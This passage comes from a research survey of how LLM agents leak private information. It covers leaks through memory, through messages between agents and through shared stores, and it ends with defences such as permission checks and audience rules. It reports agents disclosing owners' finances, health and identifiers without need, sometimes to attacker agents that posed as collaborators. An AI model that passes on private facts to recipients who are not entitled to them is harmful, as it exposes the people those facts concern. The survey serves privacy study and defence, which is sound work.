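| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Some messages disclosed facts from the wrong area of life. One told a landlord about a suspended nursing license, and another told an emergency room about a withheld bonus. More often, the models picked the right area but included facts the recipient didn't need. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed, but over five runs it also revealed 14.3% of those it didn't need.

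The 69% is the share of facts revealed inappropriately at least once, not the share of messages containing a leak, so it can only rise as a model writes more messages. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% after five runs of every task. Small risks accumulate, so a fact with a 1% chance of appearing in any one message has a 33% chance of appearing in at least one of 40.

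The risk seems to vary between facts. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of getting out in one run through the tasks, five independent runs would have revealed about 40% of them. They revealed only 25%, so some facts must be much more likely to slip out than others. That is still well above the 9.6% for a single run, and a person who sees one harmless email has learned little about the next one. An assistant that writes for someone every day will complete 40 tasks fairly quickly.

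GPT-5's result is the most revealing because GPT-5 also supplied the labels. When asked directly, it consistently labeled certain facts as inappropriate for a message, but it included some of them when it wrote the message. Ignorance of the norms therefore can't fully explain the leaks. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may reward them for passing on all available information.

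Completeness looks poor throughout, but the scoring probably exaggerates this. DeepSeek-R1 counted a fact only if the message stated its entire value, so a letter that mentioned a pay cut without the exact figure would have received no credit. For the same reason, partial leaks were not counted. The models also had no tools and wrote a single message at a time, and all date from 2024 or 2025.

### When the memory has nothing to do with the question

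Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one area of life improperly influences an answer about another. This is usually a nuisance rather than a breach of privacy, because the user is the one reading the answer. But an assistant that brings irrelevant memories into its answers may well do the same in an email to someone else.

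The test had 200 cases, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories. A model answered each question three times, and a judging model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for improper influence from the memories. The model failed a case if any of its three answers scored 3 or more. The median model failed 53% of cases. GPT-5.2 failed 4%, Claude Opus 4.5 18%, Gemini 3 Pro 59.5% and a reasoning version of Qwen3 91%. Memories about education were especially likely to appear in answers about health.

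Pulipaka and colleagues found these cases by using software to search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. People then checked that the combinations were realistic. The 53% therefore describes performance on difficult cases and is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

In a control experiment on a sample of 50 cases, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the memories with randomly chosen ones from other cases. Failure rates, which had ranged from 4% to 59.5% across models, fell to between 2% and 20%. Evidently, neither the questions alone nor the mere presence of irrelevant memories explained the original rates. Leakage was worst when the memory had some connection with the question, such as a shared theme or phrase. The email about the workshop is connected to the appointment in this way, because both concern the employee's Tuesday mornings.

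The judging model also marked some acceptable answers as failures. In a check of 52 answers, a human annotator accepted about a third of those the model had failed. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but such errors are unlikely to account for a gap as wide as the one between 4% and 91%.

### A bank balance in a work channel

*Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a case from autumn 2026 in which an agent was connected to a real bank account and a real workplace, not invented profiles. Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, was using Grok Bot, an agent made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. It posted what it called a monthly financial audit under Mac's name to his company's executive channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The post gave his bank balances and itemised his spending, down to the septic tank drains for a home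 gym he was building in a barn. When Mac confronted the agent, it apologised and offered to delete the post.

It is reasonable to ask an agent with access to a bank account for a monthly review of one's finances. The same text would have been harmless in a private chat with Mac, so the leak fits the theory of contextual integrity, in which moving information to a new setting can cause harm. However, memory may not have caused it. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer, which would make it closer to a shared storage problem. The case is good evidence that agents make this kind of mistake in real use, but it gives little indication of how often recalled memories are responsible.

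### Why telling the model to be discreet is not enough

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested three prompt instructions meant to prevent such leaks on GPT-5. The strictest was to include only the absolute minimum and put privacy above all else. Stricter wording reduced violations but also made responses less complete. The model mostly shared less overall, leaving out facts the recipient needed as well as those it should have withheld.

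An instruction like this leaves the private facts in the prompt and doesn't identify which ones are appropriate to share with the current reader. The model has to work that out again for every message. Even if the instruction reduces mistakes, the remaining ones will add up over months of use.

More specific instructions do better. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several such instructions on five models. Telling the models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced leakage but also suppressed useful recall. The best balance came from a prompt telling the model to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones before using them. An automatic process had refined this prompt using examples of the models' failures. Some of those examples came from the benchmark itself, so the prompt might do less well elsewhere.

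Pulipaka and colleagues also ran 100 cases in which the model needed its memories to answer properly. GPT-4o failed 53% of these cases and leaked in only 13% of the cross-domain ones, which suggests that it made little use of its memory. Claude Opus 4.5 failed just 2% and leaked in 18%. A better model can evidently both leak less and use its memory better, even if a stricter prompt on the same model usually improves one and worsens the other.

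Larger models and step-by-step reasoning have had mixed results. Larger Qwen-3 models did better on CIMemories only up to a point, and on PersistBench the larger of two OpenAI open models leaked more than the smaller one. Step-by-step reasoning reduced violations for a Qwen-3 model on CIMemories. On PersistBench, it helped Kimi K2 but made a larger Qwen-3 model worse.

Another approach is to keep the fact out of the prompt. Dash and colleagues use software to rewrite a user's question before it reaches memory, so that it reveals nothing sensitive about the user. The employee's question about "my appointment" might become a general one about what patients should ask. More than 94% of the rewritten questions avoided linking the sensitive information to the user while keeping roughly the same meaning. But the assistant then can't recall the appointment when the employee wants it to.

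Pulipaka and colleagues instead filtered memories at retrieval. One filter measured how similar each memory was to the request and inserted only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% reduced average leakage from 50% to 0%, but failures on the useful cases rose from 20% to 97% because the filter excluded almost every memory. When a second model chose the memories, leakage fell only from 50% to 31%, but failures on the useful cases rose only from 19% to 27%.

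Both filters select notes by relevance and don't check who is allowed to see them. A note that the employee sees a doctor on Tuesday mornings is relevant to an email about moving a Tuesday workshop, so either filter might let it through. To keep it from the colleague, the harness would need a record of who may learn about the appointment, which an ordinary memory entry doesn't include.

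## How does information spread when agents pass messages to one another?

Like an ordinary memory entry, an ordinary message between agents does not include a record of who else is allowed to learn its contents. This matters more when people divide work among several agents, because every division of a task requires a message and every recipient can write another one.

### Handing over a task

Many harnesses let an agent delegate a job by splitting it into parts and handing each part to a worker agent. The worker starts with an empty prompt, so the delegating agent has to tell it everything it needs to know.

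Suppose the coordinator proposes Tuesday at 10, and the employee's assistant asks a scheduling agent to find another time, explaining that the employee is seeing a specialist from 10 to 11. The scheduling agent answers that 11 is free, and the assistant sends the coordinator the usual reply, "not 10, but 11". Anyone who checks that reply will rightly approve it, because it doesn't mention the medical reason. But the assistant has already disclosed that reason to the scheduling agent, which only needed a list of free hours.

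The scheduling agent might then ask a third agent to book a room, and paste the assistant's message into its request as background. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this is hard to prevent because an agent that receives a request in ordinary language can't tell what the sender meant to include from what the sender should have removed, so it passes everything on. A forwarding limit like MNC's would block the copy only if the assistant had attached a scope to its message. Checking agents one at a time has the same weakness as checking steps one at a time. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that a chain can leak a good deal even if every agent in it keeps within its own privacy limit.

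*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a real case from an audit of healthcare workflows, in which a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. The software that connects agents does little to limit this kind of sharing. In CrewAI, a popular framework, messages between agents include the full context of the task, and in MetaGPT every agent in a workflow can see the others' messages. Agents may also share too much because a missing detail might ruin the task, while an extra one does it almost no harm.

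### What AgentLeak measured

AgentLeak, the benchmark from which Xu and colleagues took their 50 live scenarios, measures how often such messages contain more private information than the task requires. Its 1,000 scenarios are split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each gives the agents a task and a set of private fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number. The median scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task needs 3. Two specialists in the relevant profession judged which fields were necessary.

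If V is the set of private fields and A is the set the task needs, a channel leaks when

sim(v, content of the channel) > 0.72 for at least one v in V but not in A

Here, sim measures how closely the text matches the field in meaning. A run counts as a leak if it exposes even one unnecessary field, so the results show how many runs leaked but provide little information about how much each one leaked.

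Leak detection has three stages. Software first looks for unique markers planted in the records, then for recognisable formats such as credit card numbers. A small language model then checks whether the remaining text reveals a field in other words. This last stage accounted for 82% of the leaks in a breakdown of about 226 detections. In tests, the model missed 7.4% of real leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. A human expert agreed with 94 of 100 detections from the full process.

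El Yagoubi and colleagues defined seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the agents produce. They measured final outputs, messages and shared memory at scale and examined the other four only in smaller tests. They ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and one worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs, which they call traces.

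| Where an unnecessary private field appeared | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| At least one of these channels, two agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among agents left fewer private fields in the final output, but private fields mostly appeared in the messages between agents instead. Cooperation may have had little to do with the change in the output, because the coordinator also received a more structured description of the task, which could have shortened its answers. Counting leaks in shared memory did not increase the number of traces with a leak, since every trace with a leak in memory also had one in a message or the output.

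In 2,076 traces (41.7%), the final output contained no leak but a message or the shared memory did. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as output-only audits missing 41.7% of violations, which understates the problem because 41.7% is a share of all traces, including those with no leak. Among the two-agent runs that leaked anywhere, an audit of the outputs would have missed about 60%.

All five models leaked more often in messages than in outputs, although their rates differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of its outputs and 28.1% of its messages, GPT-4o in 17.2% and 76.8%, and Mistral Large in 47.5% and 96.2%. Healthcare had the most hidden leaks: 62.4% of its traces had a clean output but a leak elsewhere.

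Half of the scenarios included an attacker, but this made little difference. Messages leaked in 69.3% of traces without an attack and 66.3% with the strongest kind of attack, so ordinary delegation was evidently enough to cause leaks.

The exact rate is much less certain than the pattern. In a smaller test of four common frameworks, with no attacker, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but that can't be the reason, because the rate in that experiment was just as high without attacks. The choice of scenarios or the software around the models is a more likely explanation.

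All five models date from 2024, and newer ones might write more careful messages. Some evidence from a different kind of task suggests that oversharing has persisted. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 more recent agents that operate email, calendars and to-do lists for a user. Twelve leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, sometimes by sending content to a person who should not have received it.

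### Why messages leak more than answers

Part of the explanation may be that models treat other software differently from people. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four models the same records and privacy policy, and changed only the sentence that described the recipient. The models leaked in 83.3% of plain-text cases when the recipient was a person using a secure portal, and in 94.8% when it was an automated agent. Both rates are high because the researchers wrote the requests to extract private data.

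The effect almost vanished when the model had to answer in a structured format with named fields, with rates of 82.6% for a person and 83.1% for an agent. A further test on GPT-4o suggests that the technical setting matters as much as whether the recipient is a machine. The model revealed 4.2 fields on average to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the gap between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance. A similar test on Llama 3.3 did not confirm the effect of the technical setting, so the setting is at best a partial explanation.

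Common defences do little to reduce leakage in messages between agents. In a separate set of AgentLeak runs, a filter on final outputs reduced leakage in those outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced output leakage to 19% but internal leakage only to 29%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that masked unnecessary fields in messages and memory as well. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. That drop in task success seems modest, but the prototype had information about which fields each task needed. In 50 other scenarios, the researchers blocked all sharing of sensitive data between agents, and task success fell to between 35% and 65%.

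### Is an internal message a leak?

AgentLeak counts an unnecessary field in a message as a leak even if no outsider sees it. Whether that is reasonable depends on what one thinks privacy rules are for.

The argument in favour comes from data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use and share only the personal data that a purpose requires. European data protection law includes this principle, and American health privacy rules have a similar "minimum necessary" standard. Both apply inside an organisation, so a hospital's billing clerk should not read a patient's therapy notes, even though the hospital holds the notes and employs the clerk. Data minimisation also has a practical benefit, because an unneeded copy can still end up in a log or be stolen by someone who breaks into the worker agent.

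One objection is that exposure isn't harm. If the assistant and the scheduling agent run on the employee's own computer and keep no records, the specialist's name has moved from one prompt to another and no person has learned anything. El Yagoubi and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish between breaking the minimisation rule, raising the risk of a breach, and actually causing one, where data reaches an unauthorised party. They say their benchmark mainly measures broken rules, and they explicitly do not claim that every case of internal oversharing is a breach.

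The objection also affects the comparison with a single agent. A single agent has all 29 private fields in its prompt, and AgentLeak does not count that as exposure. When the harness splits the work between two agents, the same fields count as exposed once they pass from one prompt to the other. Some of the rise from 43.2% to 68.9% therefore comes from this difference in what is counted. If one company runs both agents and the same staff can read both prompts, the split may not have given anyone new access to the data.

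This makes 68.8% a poor estimate of how often people are harmed, but it does much less to justify auditing only outputs. The assistant's final reply would be the same whether the scheduling agent belonged to the employee or to an outside booking company, so an auditor has to see the message and know who received it.

Ogundoyin and Ikram ask whether each agent that received a protected field had permission to receive it. They took scenarios from AgentLeak and added agents to the groups without extending the permissions to them. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the information reached more agents. With no attacker, a protected field reached at least one added agent in 35.3% of scenarios when seven agents worked under one coordinator, and in 49.9% when the seven formed a hierarchy with two levels of delegation.

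With two agents the figure was zero, because no agents had been added to receive anything. A developer who adds a reviewing agent might well give it permission to read the case, and some of these disclosures would then be legitimate. The experiment shows what happens when developers add agents without revising the permissions, which often seems to happen as software grows.

Checking the recipient also lets a defence preserve more of the information that agents are permitted to share. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that alters a field only if the next recipient lacks permission for it. It reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%, close to the 28.3% achieved by masking every sensitive field. But it preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% for masking everything. Nearly all the remaining leaks occurred because the filter failed to recognise the protected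 field in the text, so knowing the recipient doesn't help much with paraphrases.

### How the links between agents matter

An agent that never receives a private document may still get its contents by asking other agents. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of four to six agents working together on a question. One agent, the target, had a private document in its memory. Another, the attacker, tried to collect the details by claiming it needed them for the task. The rest cooperated.

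Answering the question never required the private details. In one case, the target held a child's adoption certificate, and the group had to explain what the identification number on such a certificate is for. In each round, each agent saw the latest answers from the agents linked to it, then wrote a new answer and a note for its own memory. After up to ten rounds, the researchers counted how many of the private details the attacker's last answer contained or gave away.

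They compared six patterns of links. The table gives the average share of private details recovered in groups of six.

| How the agents were linked | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% |
| A hub, with the outer agents also in a ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| A hub only | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| A ring | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
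| A branching tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| A chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% |

More links between agents generally meant more leakage. But for GPT-4o, the differences between link patterns were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Choosing GPT-4o over Llama reduced leakage far more than any rearrangement of the links did, so a developer who can make only one improvement should probably change the model.

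Distance had a clearer effect. In a chain of six agents running on Llama, with the target at one end, an attacker next to the target recovered 21.8% of the details. An attacker two links away recovered 13.5%, and the figure fell to 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3% with each further link. Each extra link cut the share recovered by roughly half, probably because each agent along the way repeated only some of what it had read. The far attacker had enough time, since a detail needs only five rounds to cross five links and the agents had ten.

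Leakage rose steeply in the first two or three rounds and levelled off by the third or fourth. Ogundoyin and Ikram found a similar pattern in longer exchanges without an attacker, where 60% of first-time disclosures in messages, outputs, logs and files came between the first and third turns. Cutting conversations short would therefore prevent few leaks. Agents disclosed the protected field in 25.9% of turns that asked them to confirm something, and in no more than 2.7% of any other kind of turn.

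Leakage also depended on the type of information. Times and dates leaked most, followed by places, while social security numbers and similar identifiers hardly leaked at all. Models have evidently learned to treat identification numbers as sensitive. The employee's appointment in the example consists of a time and a place, the two types that leaked most.

Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical links, but Ogundoyin and Ikram found that a hierarchy exposed data to added agents more often than a group in which all agents could talk to each other (49.9% against 44.1% for seven agents). These findings seem to conflict, but the experiments measured different things. Liu and colleagues tracked one attacker, which a tree can place several links away. Ogundoyin and Ikram counted disclosure to any added agent, and in a hierarchy work must pass through intermediate agents to reach the workers.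 A hierarchy may therefore protect data from a distant agent while exposing it to every agent in between. The rankings also changed with the model and the framework, so neither result justifies a general rule about which arrangement is best.

### Agents among real people

All of these experiments used invented records. The largest body of evidence from real owners comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and their owners can only watch. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that can give an agent access to its owner's files and conversations. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the posts of 10,659 agents from the network's first week, in early 2026, and found that 34.6% had revealed sensitive information about their owners that was not in the agents' public profiles. This information ranged from job details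 to health and financial problems.

These agents revealed the information without being attacked. Luo and colleagues suggest that it came from ordinary use, since an agent that helps someone with their work all week has plenty of material when it writes a post. Agents whose posts more closely resembled their owner's writing were slightly more likely to reveal something. However, a language model identified the disclosures, and agents sometimes invent details, so a post about an owner's debts isn't proof that the debts exist. The study covers a single week of public posts by enthusiasts' agents, so it may be weak evidence about messages between agents inside a company.

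An attacker can exploit private messages between agents to spread information. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a person. It reports that one malicious message passed through six agents, and each of them disclosed private data.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can leak private data by forwarding the message that contains it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used and tried to break a small group of OpenClaw agents with email accounts, lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service. In one test, the researchers placed an invented social security number, a bank account number and medical details in an owner's emails. When someone other than the owner asked for the social security number, the agent refused. When the same person asked for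 the whole email, the agent handed it over unredacted. The agent had apparently recognised that the first request was sensitive but did not check whether the email contained the same data.

Another agent wrote an account of its first week and published it on Discord and Moltbook, naming six researchers without their consent. The same agent once said it would reply "silently via email only" about a secret, but revealed in a public Discord channel that the secret existed. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents did not reliably keep track of who could see which channel.

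Passing on information about people was sometimes useful. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their email, both agents posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. The agent that had refused recognised the request and warned the other that the researcher was probing their file systems, and the two agreed to be more careful. A rule against discussing one person's messages with another agent would have prevented the warning.

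Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not estimate how often they occur, and their participants were experts invited to cause trouble. The forwarded email is still instructive because it required no technical skill, only a request for the document instead of the number.

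## Who can read what a group of agents stores, and by which route?

An agent that writes a note to a shared memory doesn't choose who will read it, as it would when forwarding an email. Any agent with access to that memory can find the note, including one that a developer adds months later. Whether the note leaks depends on who can reach it, and agents can reach it in other ways besides the search function.

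### One system for a whole team

The benchmark *PiSAs* has 265 scenarios in which a team shares its agents, set in workplaces such as hospitals, universities and city governments. In each one, a team member has to make a decision, and colleagues know some of the relevant facts. A written policy determines the right answer. For example, a hospital coordinator has to decide where a patient goes next. Under the policy, an unstable patient stays in hospital, while a stable patient who needs help walking but has support at home leaves with home health services. The doctor knows whether the patient is stable, a physiotherapist knows whether the patient needs help walking, and a social worker knows whether the patient has support at home.

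Each fact has one label for whether the decision should take it into account and another for which team members may see it. For the employee's appointment, the first label would keep the medical reason out of a scheduling decision, and the second would let the personnel department see the reason but not the colleague. IT specialists who reviewed the labels for three of the nine kinds of task agreed with 86.5% of the first kind of label and 80.6% of the second, so the violation rates are approximate.

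The researchers compared three arrangements of agents. In the first, a single agent holds everyone's information and talks to every user. In the other two, each user has an agent that starts with only that user's information. These agents send all their messages through a coordinator in one arrangement and talk to each other directly in the other. Each of eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, ran every scenario three times with no memory and a strict instruction to protect privacy. A fact counts as misused or exposed if this happened in any of a model's three runs. The table gives averages over the eight models.

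| Arrangement | Unsuitable facts used or passed on | Hidden facts exposed to a wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8% | 100%, by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Agents talking directly | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Dividing the information among agents reduced both kinds of violation, but largely because the agents shared less of everything. They also missed many of the facts they needed. This trade-off isn't inherent in the scenarios, since each has a correct answer that requires no unsuitable fact.

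Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and arrangement. A run fails if it uses one unsuitable fact, exposes one fact to the wrong user or misses one fact it needed, so some failed runs leaked nothing. The single agent fails every time by definition, because all the users talk to it, but the other two arrangements still cover the whole range from 79.6% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra with agents talking directly had the lowest failure rate, though it made the correct decision in only 41.9% of those runs. Claude Fable 5.1 failed more often, in 87.0% of runs, but decided correctly in 71.1%.

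The models were good at leaving out facts that had nothing to do with the task. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed only 0.2% of these. But it revealed 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it did need, such as the medical reason for the employee's absence. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same weakness in personal assistants.

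A separate program that filters what the agent has gathered can help. One such program, PrivacyChecker, reduced a single agent's use of unsuitable facts to about 6%, but the agent then kept only 77.9% of the facts it needed.

### The leak that moved into memory

The researchers then gave memory to a group of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that talked to each other directly. Each agent had a private store, and all of them could read and write a shared store. This hybrid memory raised the share of needed facts the agents gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy.

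With memory, the share of unsuitable facts that appeared in messages between the agents also fell, from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest privacy instruction. But the agents were sending fewer messages, because they could read in memory what they would otherwise have asked for. Counting both memory and messages, the share of hidden facts exposed to the wrong users rose from 14.9–28.0% without memory to 35.6–50.0% with it, depending on the privacy instruction. An auditor who read only the messages would have concluded that memory improved privacy, just as an auditor who read only AgentLeak's final outputs would have missed the leaks in its messages.

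*PiSAs* counts a fact as exposed once it enters a store that the wrong user's agent can read, even if that agent never reads it. The shared store had no access rules, so privacy depended entirely on each agent choosing the right store for each note. The result shows that a leading model can't be trusted to sort its own notes, but not how a store with access rules would perform.

Each run covered a single task, and the memory lasted only for that run, so the experiment could not detect the problem in the appointment example, where a note surfaces in an unrelated task five weeks later. There were also no attackers, and all the users cooperated. Hostile users would probably make leaks more common, and so would longer use, since Mireshghallah and colleagues found that violations accumulated as an assistant completed more tasks.

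A fact passes through several stages before it reaches another user's memory, and a different method can show which stages it got through. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) hides invented private facts in an agent's working files, such as a half-completed loan application named form.txt. It measures how often the agent opens the file, and whether the fact reaches the record from which software writes memories, the user's own store, or another user's store. If most facts disappear before the last stage, the memory-writing software is working as intended. The labels marking facts as private come from individual people's answers to a privacy survey, so the same kind of fact may be private for one user and not for another.

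### Why relevance isn't permission

Most memory systems search by similarity. They turn each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with related meanings. They do the same with the question and return the notes whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

This comparison does not depend on who is asking. If the employee and the colleague both ask about the employee's Tuesday mornings, they get the same notes in the same order. A prying question often works especially well because it closely resembles the note it is meant to find, so a better search engine would make the problem worse.

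*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues with invented users. They traced leaks between users to searches of a shared store, which returned other people's entries. Each of three remedies blocked the leak: giving every user a separate store, filtering the search by owner, and checking the owner of each result before it entered the prompt.

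Separate stores are the simplest of these to understand, but their overhead grows with the number of users. *RedMem-Store* (2026) describes the memory service of the social network RedNote, which has to serve 400 million users. A separate collection for each user would need its own indexes, settings and log of recent changes, however few notes it held. A single shared collection spreads that overhead across users but relies on a filter by user ID to keep their notes apart. Separate stores also don't suit a team that wants to share some notes, because a note that belongs in two people's stores has to be stored twice.

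### Filtering before or after ranking

The filter can run before or after the software ranks notes by similarity. Suppose a search returns the 20 closest notes and the colleague is allowed to read one note in ten. If the filter runs after the ranking, and permission is unrelated to similarity, the colleague will get two notes on average. The store may hold many other relevant notes that the colleague is allowed to read but that ranked below the first 20. The short list may also suggest to the colleague that the store holds notes on the subject that they aren't allowed to see.

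Filtering by visibility before searching avoids both problems. *AIM* (2026), a design for memory shared by several users and agents, searches only the records visible to the current user, then reorders them by topic and with a language model. But AIM has only two visibility settings, public and private to the owner, so a note for the manager but not the colleague would fit neither.

Filtering afterwards can be just as confidential if nothing reads the notes before the filter runs. A language model that reorders the results has to read them, so the filter has to run before that step in a system like AIM. The later the filter runs, the more software handles notes that the user isn't allowed to see, and the more places a mistake can happen. But the order of these steps matters much less than whether every request goes through the filter.

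### One service, two ways to read

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this on a working commercial service, MemClaw, which they had built themselves. MemClaw stores memories for companies whose agents work in groups. A record may be open to the whole company, to one group or to a single agent. They wrote the requirement as a rule:

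w ∈ r ⇒ auth(a, s, G)

An agent may receive a record only if the policy entitles the agent to read records with that record's scope. The rule applies however the agent gets the record.

The test used four groups of six agents, all belonging to one company. One agent in each group wrote two secrets, one for its group and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then looked for all eight secrets, which made 192 attempts. The policy allowed 28 of these and forbade 164.

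Search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden attempts (44%) and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 permitted ones. Each agent searched for the secret's exact wording, which makes it as easy as possible to find, so 44% is not an estimate for everyday questions. Margalit and colleagues explain that MemClaw filtered by group, but that the filter operated alongside the similarity ranking. This explains little, because a working filter would remove a forbidden record however closely it matched the search.

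The totals suggest a simpler explanation, that search returned every group secret to everyone and never returned a private one. That would produce exactly 72 leaks and 4 misses, because each of the four group secrets was off limits to the 18 agents in other groups, and four other attempts were by agents looking for their own private secrets. This is only an inference from the totals, but the event logs Margalit and colleagues published should settle it.

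In a second experiment in the same study, agents searched 80 times for facts that belonged to another group in the same company and found none. Members of that group found the facts in 117 of 120 attempts. Margalit and colleagues don't reconcile the failed searches with the 72 leaks, so it is unclear how well MemClaw's search enforces group limits.

The other way to read a record is by direct lookup, in which an agent that knows the record's identifier fetches it without searching. Margalit and colleagues first tried this with a company-wide key, which returned all 164 forbidden secrets. Such a key is supposed to read everything, so this was not in itself a fault. They then used keys tied to individual agents. An agent at trust level 1 may read only its own group's records, while one at level 2 may also read those of other groups.

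The level 1 agent fetched another group's record anyway. MemClaw had correctly identified the agent and passed that identity to the lookup code, but that code checked only that the record belonged to the agent's company. Anyone at the company with a record's identifier could therefore read it. People don't usually treat identifiers as secrets, and an agent might well paste one into a message or a log.

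MemClaw's developers fixed the lookup code the next day. In a new test, all 36 forbidden reads by level 1 agents failed, and all 36 reads of other groups' records by level 2 agents succeeded. A refused agent now gets the reply "not found", which doesn't reveal whether the record exists. Thirty-six attempts is a small sample, but the check is a fixed comparison, so it should give the same result every time.

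The fix applied search's existing filter to lookups. That filter had let through 72 of the 164 forbidden secrets, and Margalit and colleagues did not retest search or test whether one company could read another's records. They had an obvious interest in a good result, but that probably doesn't explain the findings, which are unflattering.

MemClaw's developers had defined scopes and trust levels and built a way to identify each agent, but a comparison missing from one piece of code undid this. Anderson's requirement that a monitor check every access is aimed at this kind of mistake. A developer who adds a new way to read a store must also add the check or, better, put the check inside the store so that no route can avoid it.

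### Routes that don't look like reading

People and programs also manage memories, and those operations need the same check. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, describes how an operator responsible for one agent's memories could guess or find the identifier of another agent's memory and, without a further check, approve, delete or merge it. The software therefore carries out a change only if the memory belongs to the operator's agent, and it words every refusal identically so that the error reveals nothing. However, all operators share one credential, so the software can't separate one person's permissions from another's.

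Background maintenance is easier to overlook, because no agent asks for it. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a job that looks for near-duplicates across a whole store and hides the less important record of each pair. The job ignored who owned the records. One user, Alice, could not read the records of another user, Bob, but a maintenance report could show her that the job had hidden one of them. She would then know that Bob had a record very similar to one of hers. In principle, the colleague could write "sees a specialist on Tuesday mornings" into the shared memory and see whether the job found a match.

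The same job let one user suppress another's memories by writing similar notes and marking them as more important. After the fix, the job compared records only when they had the same owner, so it could still merge duplicates within one agent's memory.

MemClaw has a related problem that affects accuracy more than privacy. It rejects a new note that closely resembles an old one, but a correction often resembles the note it corrects. "Available Tuesdays at 10" differs from the coordinator's mistaken note by one word. In a test with contradictory notes, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 writes, partly because the test's wording was repetitive. Whenever it accepted both notes, it correctly marked the older one as outdated, but a false note about a person may survive if MemClaw rejects the correction.

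### Deciding the audience before the model reads

A check on stored records works best if it runs before any of them reach the prompt. Filtering the model's answer comes too late to keep a fact from the model, which may reveal it in a form the filter doesn't recognise. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for a personal assistant that talks to its owner privately and also takes part in conversations with other people. A remembered fact may enter the prompt only if

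V ⊆ A

V is the set of people who can see the current conversation, and A is the set who were present when the assistant learned the fact. The harness can include the fact in the prompt only if everyone in V is also in A. Information-flow control makes the same comparison before data goes out, but here the harness makes it when building the prompt.

Suppose the employee's assistant has learned three facts in three conversations. The rule would admit them as follows.

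| Fact | Who was present | Employee alone | Employee and manager | Employee, manager and colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reason for the appointment | Employee | Yes | No | No |
| The project is running late | Employee and manager | Yes | Yes | No |
| The workshop has a room | All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many existing systems tag each memory with a user's name. The manager's name would not be enough here, because the manager took part in two of the conversations and the tag wouldn't show which of them the colleague had missed. Under Liu's rule, the manager can still bring up the room in a private chat, because a smaller group may always see what a larger one has seen.

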